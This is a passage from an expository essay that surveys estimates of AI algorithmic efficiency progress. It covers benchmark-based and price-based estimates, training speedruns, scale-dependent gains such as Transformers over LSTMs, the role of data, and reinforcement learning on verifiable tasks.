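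The two models are about 5.2 years apart, so if *g* is the total saving, the yearly saving is *g*^(1/5.2). A yearly factor of 2 gives *g* = 2^5.2, or about 37, and a factor of 5 gives *g* = 5^5.2, or about 4,300. The older approach would therefore have needed between about 37 and 4,300 times GPT-3's compute to match gpt-oss-20b. The total is uncertain by a factor of more than 100, but the yearly saving is uncertain by a factor of only 2.5, because it is roughly the fifth root of the total.

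The reference line has the same bias as the one that Thompson and colleagues fitted to chess programs. Some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute, so the estimated saving is too small. However, gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and can use more compute on each answer than GPT-3 did, which pushes the estimate up.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers often cannot follow a single benchmark for years. Most benchmarks saturate within a year or two, meaning that the best models approach full marks, while older models score near zero on new benchmarks.

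Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connected 38 benchmarks through the models that had taken several of them. They assumed that model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* is

σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C*_m is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, *α*_b is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 models put all the models on one scale, where GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65.

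They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C*_m = *k* log *F* + *b*.

Here *b* is the quality of the methods (no longer a benchmark), and *k* is how much capability rises with compute. *k* averaged 0.168 when measured within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family share methods and differ mainly in scale. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, log *F* would have to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability is estimated to fall about 6-fold each year.

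The calculation is very sensitive to *k*, which was estimated from just twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a 4-fold saving, while Llama 3.1 gives a *k* of 0.12 and a 20-fold saving. It is unclear why Llama 3.1 differs so much. Estimating *k* from every model with known compute gives a saving of only 2.7-fold, but this estimate has the same bias as the line through OpenAI's models.

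The paper also fits lines through the cheapest models. The median estimate is a 10-fold improvement in efficiency a year, with a range from 2-fold to 400-fold. Models with capabilities between 1.3 and 1.6 give 300-fold, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10-fold. A real difference between such similar levels of capability is hard to believe, so most of the spread must be noise.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizon, a measure closer to practical work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, growing about 3.3-fold a year.

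Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute gave a horizon 2.8 times as long. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year at that rate, effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year (3.3^(1/0.454)). Training compute grew roughly 4-fold, which leaves about 3.5-fold for algorithmic progress, the figure in the paper. Its 95% interval runs from 2 to 37. Whitfill and colleagues are cautious about the estimate because the exponent comes from only two families, and for Qwen they had to infer time horizons from ordinary benchmarks.

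### Evidence from prices and speed records

Outsiders rarely know how much compute went into a commercial model, but they can see what it costs to use. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. This accounts for reasoning models that have a low price per token but produce very long answers. By this measure, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025.

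Part of that fall in prices came from competition and cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to costs because any company can download them and sell access. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a saving of about 3-fold a year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the result as 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It treats the similarity to the 8.4-month halving in pretraining as agreement between two measurements of the same kind of progress. That seems too generous, because a developer can lower inference costs by raising training compute, training a small model for unusually long so that it is cheaper to run. By the paper's figures, a tenfold saving in inference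 takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. The two rates could therefore easily have differed.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, is closer to an experiment. The training data, the eight chips and the approximate model size (about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2) stay the same, and every record comes with its code and training curve. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compared the 2026 records with GPT-2 from 2019 and found that the number of operations required had fallen about 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year. Adding a rough tenfold gain from better data, and better use of it, raises the rate to 2.2-fold a year.

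Nearly all the time saved in the speedrun since 2024 came from needing fewer operations. Code that runs the same operations faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Counting operations therefore captures most of the improvement in training time, which developers care about along with money.

These rates are lower than most of the others, partly because the contest's design rules out gains from changing the model's size. Some entries exploit quirks of the contest, and its founder doesn't expect every trick to work in larger models. Earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues gave a similar rate of 1.58-fold a year at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but extrapolating them to 10²³ FLOP gives 2.23-fold a year, because some improvements save more compute at larger scales.

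### Differences among developers

A formula with a single time term treats efficiency as something all developers share on a given date. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their regression is

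ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log *c* + *δ*_t + *ν*_j + *ε*,

where *y* is the score and *c* is training compute. The other terms are the effect of the release period (*δ*_t), the effect of the developer (*ν*_j), and whatever is peculiar to the individual model (*ε*). Ten times the compute raises the left side by 0.79, so anything else that raises it by 0.79 counts as a tenfold gain in efficiency.

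Between the first period and the last, the efficiency gains that reached the whole field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly gain was roughly 3.4-fold, close to the historical baseline.

The differences between developers were much larger. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers as a group, and Microsoft used it about 61 times as efficiently. Even after accounting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Two models released by the same company in the same period can apparently differ in efficiency by more than the gain from several years of shared progress.

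Microsoft's factor probably reflects a good deal of other people's compute. Its Phi models learned from synthetic text written by a larger model, but the regression counts only the compute used to train the small model itself. Mertens and colleagues list datasets and teacher models among the possible sources of a company's advantage, so they don't attribute the whole factor to better algorithms.

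The estimated rate of progress also depends heavily on the method. In their data, the least compute used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among the major developers and almost 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. Even spread over the full 30 months of data, these are about 5-fold and 36-fold a year, while the regression estimates that the field as a whole gained 3.4-fold a year. A line through the models that used the least compute also reflects the lead of the most efficient developer, the strength of that developer's best model, and any errors that understate a model's compute.

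At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. Training compute for the top model in their data grew nearly 5,000-fold, a much larger factor than 7.5. That growth is measured from Llama 2 70B, the top model in their first period. It would have been smaller if measured from GPT-4, a stronger model released in the same period. The Rosetta Stone paper attributes a larger share of progress to methods: capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods could have produced about 0.3 of that with compute held fixed. Its data also run later and include more reasoning models.

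### Why the estimates differ

| Source | What it measures | Saving per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3, later 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability across 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model at a given index score | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 around a guess of 20 |
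| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Inference cost at a given score | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Shared progress on MMLU-Pro | about 3.4-fold | none given |
| Gundlach, 2026 | Small model, fixed loss | 1.6-fold, or 2.2 with better data | none given |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The low estimates in the table mostly describe pretraining, inference or the average developer. The high ones come from finding the model that reaches a given score with the least compute, which is the relevant measure for anyone worried about how quickly a capability will spread. These different definitions explain part of the disagreement, but the data also have several problems that a shared definition wouldn't fix.

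The models with known training compute are a small and unusual sample. As a result, the 2025 paper used twelve Llama models to estimate how capability relates to compute. If the first model to reach a given score has no compute estimate, the trend line has to start from a later model, which may have been much more or much less efficient than the first.

Benchmark scores include the benefits of post-training, but compute estimates often cover only pretraining, because there is little public data on post-training compute. The missing compute makes progress look faster than it is, and the error grows as developers use more compute for post-training. The 2024 study avoids this error by measuring only pretraining loss, so it misses the gains from reasoning training.

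Developers may also tune their models to well-known benchmarks without making them equally better at other work. The Rosetta Stone paper tested for this by comparing models' capability on benchmarks for which AI companies had published scores and on other benchmarks. Models were only 0.12 units more capable on the benchmarks with published scores, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence against selective tuning to well-known benchmarks, but it doesn't rule out broader tuning, since companies can train for the kinds of question that both groups contain.

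Assuming that developers' methods are equally efficient can bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in either direction. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this bias arises when a developer's choice of compute depends on the quality of its methods. Suppose that one developer has ten times the compute of another and methods that are twice as efficient. Its effective compute is 20 times greater, but a formula that assumes equal methods attributes the whole advantage to the tenfold difference in compute. The formula therefore overestimates the value of compute and attributes too little of the improvement over time to algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods instead have the least compute, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too high. In the guide, Ho accepts the criticism and says that the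 true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 paper's estimate.

Some evidence suggests very little progress on certain tasks. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted this limit to earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of six benchmarks the limit still held, with the share of later models below it within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the limit kept rising.

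If methods were improving 10-fold a year on every task, later models should have broken through all six limits. One possible explanation is that the original limit already reflected the best post-training of its time, so ordinary later models were only catching up. Another is that recent progress has been much faster in mathematics than in most other subjects. In either case, a single rate for "language models" hides large differences between models or between subjects.

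The low estimates agree surprisingly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three of them as halving times: 8 months from the 2024 study, 7½ months from inference prices, and 6 months from a guess of about 4-fold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei can see compute figures that outsiders can't, so his guess is some evidence. But the first figure describes pretraining up to 2023 and the second describes the price of running models after that, so neither directly confirms the other.

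Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year is higher because Ho tries to include post-training. It is an informal judgment that Ho suggests could easily change. Given the gap between the baseline of 3-fold and this guess, the evidence supports "several-fold a year" but not much more precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, lists software efficiency among the causes of AI progress and gives yearly rates for training compute (5-fold) and chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold), but none for software.

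## Why a single yearly rate can mislead

A rate such as "several-fold a year" leaves out how much compute the developer was using. Some improvements give larger efficiency gains at larger scales, so their benefit grows with compute budgets even if nobody invents anything new. A forecaster who extends the measured rate is therefore partly assuming that compute budgets will keep growing.

### Parallel curves and steeper ones

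Suppose that an old method's error falls with training compute as *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), and a new method's as *L* = *a*′*C*^(−*b*′). With both axes logarithmic, each is a straight line. To find the saving at a budget *C*, we work out how much compute *C*_old the old method would need to match the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

*g*(*C*) = *C*_old/*C* = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/*b*) · *C*^(*b*′/*b* − 1).

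If *b*′ equals *b*, the last exponent is zero, the lines are parallel, and the saving is the same at every budget. If *b*′ is 1.5 times *b*, the exponent is 0.5, and a budget 100 times larger makes the saving 10 times larger. Chess engines show a similar pattern, since the saving from switching between two programs depends on the level of play.

Anson Ho draws both cases in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and adds that the new line could also be flatter. Researchers have found both kinds of slope change. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes training recipes whose saving grows with scale, with the best reaching 1.55-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses experiments with two newer optimizers (rules for adjusting the parameters) whose saving shrank from about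 1.4-fold in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion.

Most published estimates assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls at the same rate at every scale. In their study of 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they didn't have enough data to test this.

### Taking a Transformer apart

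In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study to particular inventions. The yearly rates of 1.58-fold for small models and 2.23-fold for large ones come from this paper.

They began with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 and used in nearly all current language models. A Transformer can draw on every earlier token directly, while its predecessor, the LSTM, processes one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In each test, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

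| Modern component | Older component | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.87-fold |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original schedule | under 1.05-fold |

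Multiplying these savings from separate experiments exaggerates the total. Based on their separate tests, Gundlach and colleagues expected four of the modern components to cut compute 3.4-fold together, but a Transformer with all four older parts needed only 1.3 times as much compute as the modern one. They suggest that an older part might work worse in a modern model than alongside other older parts, like a Model T engine in a modern car. They also found that papers proposing a new method reported much larger savings than later papers that compared several methods.

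At this scale, moving from an LSTM to the modern Transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues used other people's results to estimate that changes they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. One of these was mixture of experts, which divides a network into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The combined gain is under 100-fold, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

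### An advantage that grows with compute

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted 1.9 for the unpredictability of text, the loss fell as *C*^(−0.067) for LSTMs and *C*^(−0.093) for Transformers. The exponent on *C* in the formula for the saving is therefore 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Epoch AI estimated from the curves that the advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

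Changes to the Transformer's components since 2017 shifted the line slightly but barely changed its slope, which was 0.089 with the older components and 0.093 with the modern ones.

The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into the model, but in 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow about equally. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues implies that following the 2020 advice wasted almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP but made training take about seven times as much compute as necessary at 10²³ FLOP.

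Gundlach and colleagues extend the gains to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which they treat as the compute frontier for 2025, and get a total of 21,400-fold. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers, still sized by the 2020 advice, contributes 846-fold, the Chinchilla correction nearly 10-fold, and everything else about 2.5-fold. Because the gains multiply, they compare logarithms, which puts the share of the two large changes at 91%. With the smaller budgets of 2023, the total is 6,930-fold, within about a factor of 3 of the 22,000 they set out to explain. They kept this figure in the version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

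*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* removes the scale-dependent changes from the 6,930-fold gain, which leaves a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or about 9% a year. This rate underestimates progress at a fixed amount of compute, because the Transformer, one of the changes removed, also helps small models. According to Gundlach, the total gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP was still 155-fold.

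### Five orders of magnitude past the data

The largest Transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷. Extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP means extending the Transformer trend line by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM trend line by more than six. In Epoch AI's guide, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. Trends in small models can weaken in larger ones, as the fading advantage of the newer optimizers shows.

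Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain depends on the difference between the two slopes. Varying that difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives a total for 2023 between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The central value in this test is 3,360-fold, about half the headline figure. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout this range, so the paper's conclusion about the sources of progress is much more robust than its estimate of the total.

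Other experimental choices could have made the measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers too large or too small. There was little published guidance on scaling up LSTMs, and further tuning might narrow the gap. For example, turning off dropout, a standard setting, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But the training sequences were only 128 tokens long, and earlier work attributes the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, so the experiments may understate its advantage.

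Gundlach and colleagues also assumed that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed 2-fold at any scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the saving keeps growing with compute. The estimated saving is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates conflict, but if either is right, scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

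The experiments leave out better data and post-training, as well as methods invented after mid-2023. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some inventions barely reduce the number of operations but make training stable enough for developers to build larger models.

The yearly rate also depends on which older method is used as the reference. Suppose developers keep training the same kind of Transformer, with mixture of experts, on ever larger budgets. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but if mixture of experts halves the compute needed at every scale, it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

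### Training contests at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun fixes model size, which removes most of the effect of scale. The contest's rate is about 1.6-fold a year, which Gundlach calls suspiciously close to the 1.58-fold from the laboratory experiments.

The close match between the two yearly rates must be partly luck. The experiments' rate of 1.58 is an average over 2012 to 2023 that includes the switch to Transformers, but the contest starts from GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the contest's trend implies 6.8-fold. The contest's quirks may explain part of this gap, and Gundlach suspects that the experiments also missed some inventions.

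The same 155-fold gain gives different yearly rates depending on the period it is spread over. Gundlach spreads it over eleven years, which gives 1.58-fold a year. Forethought spreads it over 2017 to 2025, which gives about 1.9-fold a year, or a doubling every 13 months. With growing compute, the doubling time over those eight years would be about 7 months.

None of the contest's improvements clearly belongs to the strongly scale-dependent kind. They save only slightly less in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 124 million. Methods that help only at much larger scales would probably not succeed in a contest to train one small model quickly, so their absence from the records is weak evidence that they are rare.

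### Better data

GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If methods had become 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between the two releases. Ho finds this hard to believe when he compares the designs. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture of experts and newer forms of attention and position encoding, but both models are Transformers. He suggests in Epoch AI's guide that much of the gain came from better training text.

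Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, had made the argument more strongly. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. By his account, their designs are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better because its developers trained it on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, so it may well be better at answering questions about forgotten internet forums, but nobody tests for that. As evidence of spending on data, Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which produce training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

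Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can save even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the teacher's training, so an estimate based on the small model alone shows a more than 30-fold saving. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but Ho notes that it doesn't let a developer whose best model used 10²⁵ FLOP surpass that model with the same amount of compute. It therefore contributes much more to catch-up progress than to frontier progress.

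Millidge proposed separating the effects of model design and data by training old and new designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports such an experiment. Patel's team combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

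Those two factors multiply to 44, but switching from the oldest recipe and data to the newest cut compute by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The team describes the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. But effects that add in scores don't necessarily multiply as compute savings, and here they didn't. Gundlach and colleagues found the same problem when they combined separate savings.

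Careful data selection may also matter less for large models. Patel's team argues that a small model has limited capacity, so its training data must be more selective, while a large one has room for lower-quality text and would be harmed more by repeating a small, clean collection. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did worse than no filtering at higher compute.

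Gundlach thinks that part of the gain that seems to come from better data comes from using data better. A later copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's score on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training tokens, but OpenAI had probably trained the original on the same text many times, while the copy was trained on each page only once. Gundlach guesses that better text accounts for only a 2- to 4-fold gain when the amount of data is fixed. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's view for specialized benchmarks, such as hard mathematics.

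The data explanation and the scale explanation partly explain different measurements. Ho's 2024 estimate used loss on fixed test sets, and better training text lowers that loss only a little. Data therefore can't explain much of the 22,000-fold gain, but it can explain much of the faster rates that researchers find with benchmarks. The Gundlach paper's experiments never tested data, and one of its co-authors warns against attributing the paper's missing factor of 3 to data. The warning is in a comment on *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay.

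Gains from better data sometimes can't be separated from gains from better algorithms. A commenter on a related post observed that AlphaGo Zero's training games were data, but a better algorithm had produced them.

### Byrnes's critique and the replies

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the familiar exponential rates misdescribe algorithmic progress. He thinks the Transformer was a large advance, and that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have raised efficiency perhaps another 10-fold, or about 30% a year. Better data and reasoning training also matter a great deal, but he counts them separately.

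One explanation of Ho's 2024 rate uses a thought experiment. Suppose developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models. If Transformers' advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger by 2025, a study could report tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018 even though the algorithms stayed the same.

A commenter replied that Ho's data contain many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute at different times. If later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size, the method should show no progress in those years. This argument is right in principle, but training compute also rose over time in the data, and the commenter agrees that the results are very noisy. Scale could explain a good part of Ho's rate, but neither side measured how much.

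Byrnes is also sceptical of Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, which Byrnes takes to imply at least 3,000-fold over seven years. He suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity in use might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers then get the share back to 60%, the company might count a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, while outsiders already count all the new chips as extra compute.

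Commenters objected that Amodei was describing the current rate. His wording supports this, since he gave 1.68-fold a year as the estimate from 2020 and said the pace had probably increased. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total would be about 800-fold, much less than 3,000 but far more than Byrnes's 10.

The comments strengthened his case on engineering. One commenter collected published figures for the share of chip capacity that large training runs use, which rose from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024. A gain of less than twofold can't sustain an exponential trend, and the share can't exceed 100%.

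The same commenter listed many techniques in recent Chinese models that the Gundlach paper hadn't tested. Gundlach answered that the paper's coverage ended in 2023 by design, and Byrnes raised his estimate from a range of 3- to 5-fold up to 10-fold. Another reader objected that small experiments could easily miss large benefits at scale. Byrnes accepts that the paper may contain minor inaccuracies, but if this objection is right, they could be major, and his post doesn't rule that out.

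As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a factor of about 600. He divides this into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. Apart from the hardware figure, these are guesses that he chose so that the factors would multiply to 600. The check shows that his account is possible, but a different division would fit as well.

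### If compute growth slows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate inputs to progress. But if larger compute budgets cause some of the efficiency gains, a slowdown in compute growth also slows efficiency growth, and both reduce the growth of effective compute.

If compute grows 5-fold a year and measured efficiency grows 3-fold, using an LSTM as the reference, effective compute grows 15-fold. With the slopes from the Gundlach experiments, larger budgets alone raise the Transformer's advantage by 5^0.39, or about 1.9-fold a year, which leaves 1.6-fold for new methods. If compute growth then drops to 2-fold, a forecaster who treats the factors as independent will expect effective compute to grow 6-fold. But the Transformer's advantage will grow only 1.3-fold, so effective compute will grow by 2 × 1.3 × 1.6, or about 4-fold. If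 compute stops growing, effective compute will grow 1.6-fold instead of the 3-fold the forecaster expects.

Forecasters can also count the Transformer's steeper slope twice when they convert effective compute into performance. Ten times the compute lowers a Transformer's reducible loss by 19%. An LSTM needs 24 times the compute for the same reduction, so measured against an LSTM, the Transformer's effective compute rises 24-fold. A forecaster who puts that 24 into the Transformer's scaling law, which already includes the steeper slope, will predict a 26% reduction instead of 19%.

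It is uncertain how much of current progress would slow in this way. In Epoch AI's guide, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. But post-training might also depend on scale, since reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2. Forethought thinks this is likely but finds no conclusive evidence.

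Whether efficiency gains depend on growing budgets matters for proposals to limit training runs. One proposed international agreement would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall depends on growing budgets, the cap by itself would stay effective for longer. Restricting research while budgets keep growing would work less well, because good methods are easier to notice at larger scale. For example, if researchers had missed the Transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100-fold.

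Forecasters also can't learn from past rates what they would find at compute budgets nobody has tried. Forethought therefore thinks scale-dependence could lower or raise estimates of future progress at constant compute, including progress from AI systems that do AI research. The measured rate at a fixed budget is lower than people believed, but larger budgets may make it possible to use methods that would have looked useless in any earlier experiment.

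## From games to tasks whose answers can be checked

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming much as DeepMind trained its Go systems, using software to score each attempt. If efficiency gains in games help predict gains in other work, they should do so first for these tasks.

The argument that they carry over needs five premises:

1. The techniques that made game-playing systems efficient also work on other tasks.
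2. The savings persist when developers use more compute and the tasks get harder.
3. The system can practise without limit on problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for it.
4. Every attempt gets a cheap and correct score.
5. The score measures what people care about.

Go comes close to meeting all five. If a task fails one of them, its efficiency may still improve, but the doubling times from games are no longer a reason to expect it. In mathematics and code, a program can compare an answer with the right one or run a set of tests, so scoring takes little compute and is mostly correct. These subjects are therefore good for testing whether the techniques are general, whether the savings last, and whether developers can find enough suitable practice problems.

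### Training on verifiable rewards

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical procedure for a model with 8 billion parameters, already pretrained on text and fine-tuned on examples:

1. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each. A solution can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of final answer.
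2. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward *r*. In the simplest case, *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the average reward of the 16 solutions to the same problem, which gives each solution its advantage, *r* − mean(*r*). If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in the others less likely.
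5. The updated model moves on to new problems, and eventually returns to the old ones.

All the tokens in a solution share one score, so training also makes a mistaken step more likely if the solution reached the correct answer. AlphaZero's search gave it a separate target for every move, but this procedure has no equivalent. If all 16 solutions succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

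### A tenfold gain, with mathematics ahead

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much compute this kind of training saves. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores among OpenAI's GPT models. They estimated from the curve that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match the GPQA Diamond score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was probably built from GPT-4o. Across that test and two sets of competition mathematics problems, early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with roughly ten times the pretraining compute, while using probably less than 20% more training compute.

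The central estimate for Anthropic's models was similar, with a range from 1 to 100. Reasoning training and longer answers contributed about equally, or roughly threefold each if the total is tenfold. With extended thinking turned on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Part of the compute saved in training is therefore used later, each time the model answers a question.

Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to work with, had to guess which reasoning model came from which base model, and ignored other improvements from the same period. A tenfold gain from one invention is also a single step, so it doesn't give a yearly rate.

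Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. Two of the benchmarks with little improvement involve working out where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. They warn that benchmarks generally favour closed questions with checkable answers, the tasks where reasoning models do best.

Zhang and colleagues also found that mathematics stood out: the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute kept rising in mathematics but was stable on four other tests. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the attainable score on the hardest level of a competition mathematics test rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data cover, while the score on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, rose from 15% to 52%. These estimates hold model size fixed instead of compute, so longer training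 may explain part of both increases.

At fixed compute, the limit in mathematics rose mainly for models with the most pretraining and hardly at all for smaller ones, which looks like another scale-dependent improvement. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with no post-training score close to the limit on knowledge tests but far below it in mathematics, so post-training can raise mathematics scores much more.

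Fast progress seems to require both answers that a program can check and a developer who decides to train on the task. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests that a program can easily mark, yet the limit on both stayed the same. (Ho and Berg's ninefold gain on GPQA came from commercial models that could reason at length, while Zhang and colleagues mostly studied open-weight models.) Epoch AI found something similar when it looked for a speed-up in AI progress. The three measures that accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers had explicitly targeted. The fourth, WeirdML V2, also requires working code but allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and it showed no acceleration. Developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions, although a speed-up would have been hard to detect with only a year of earlier data.

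### A general method with specialised results

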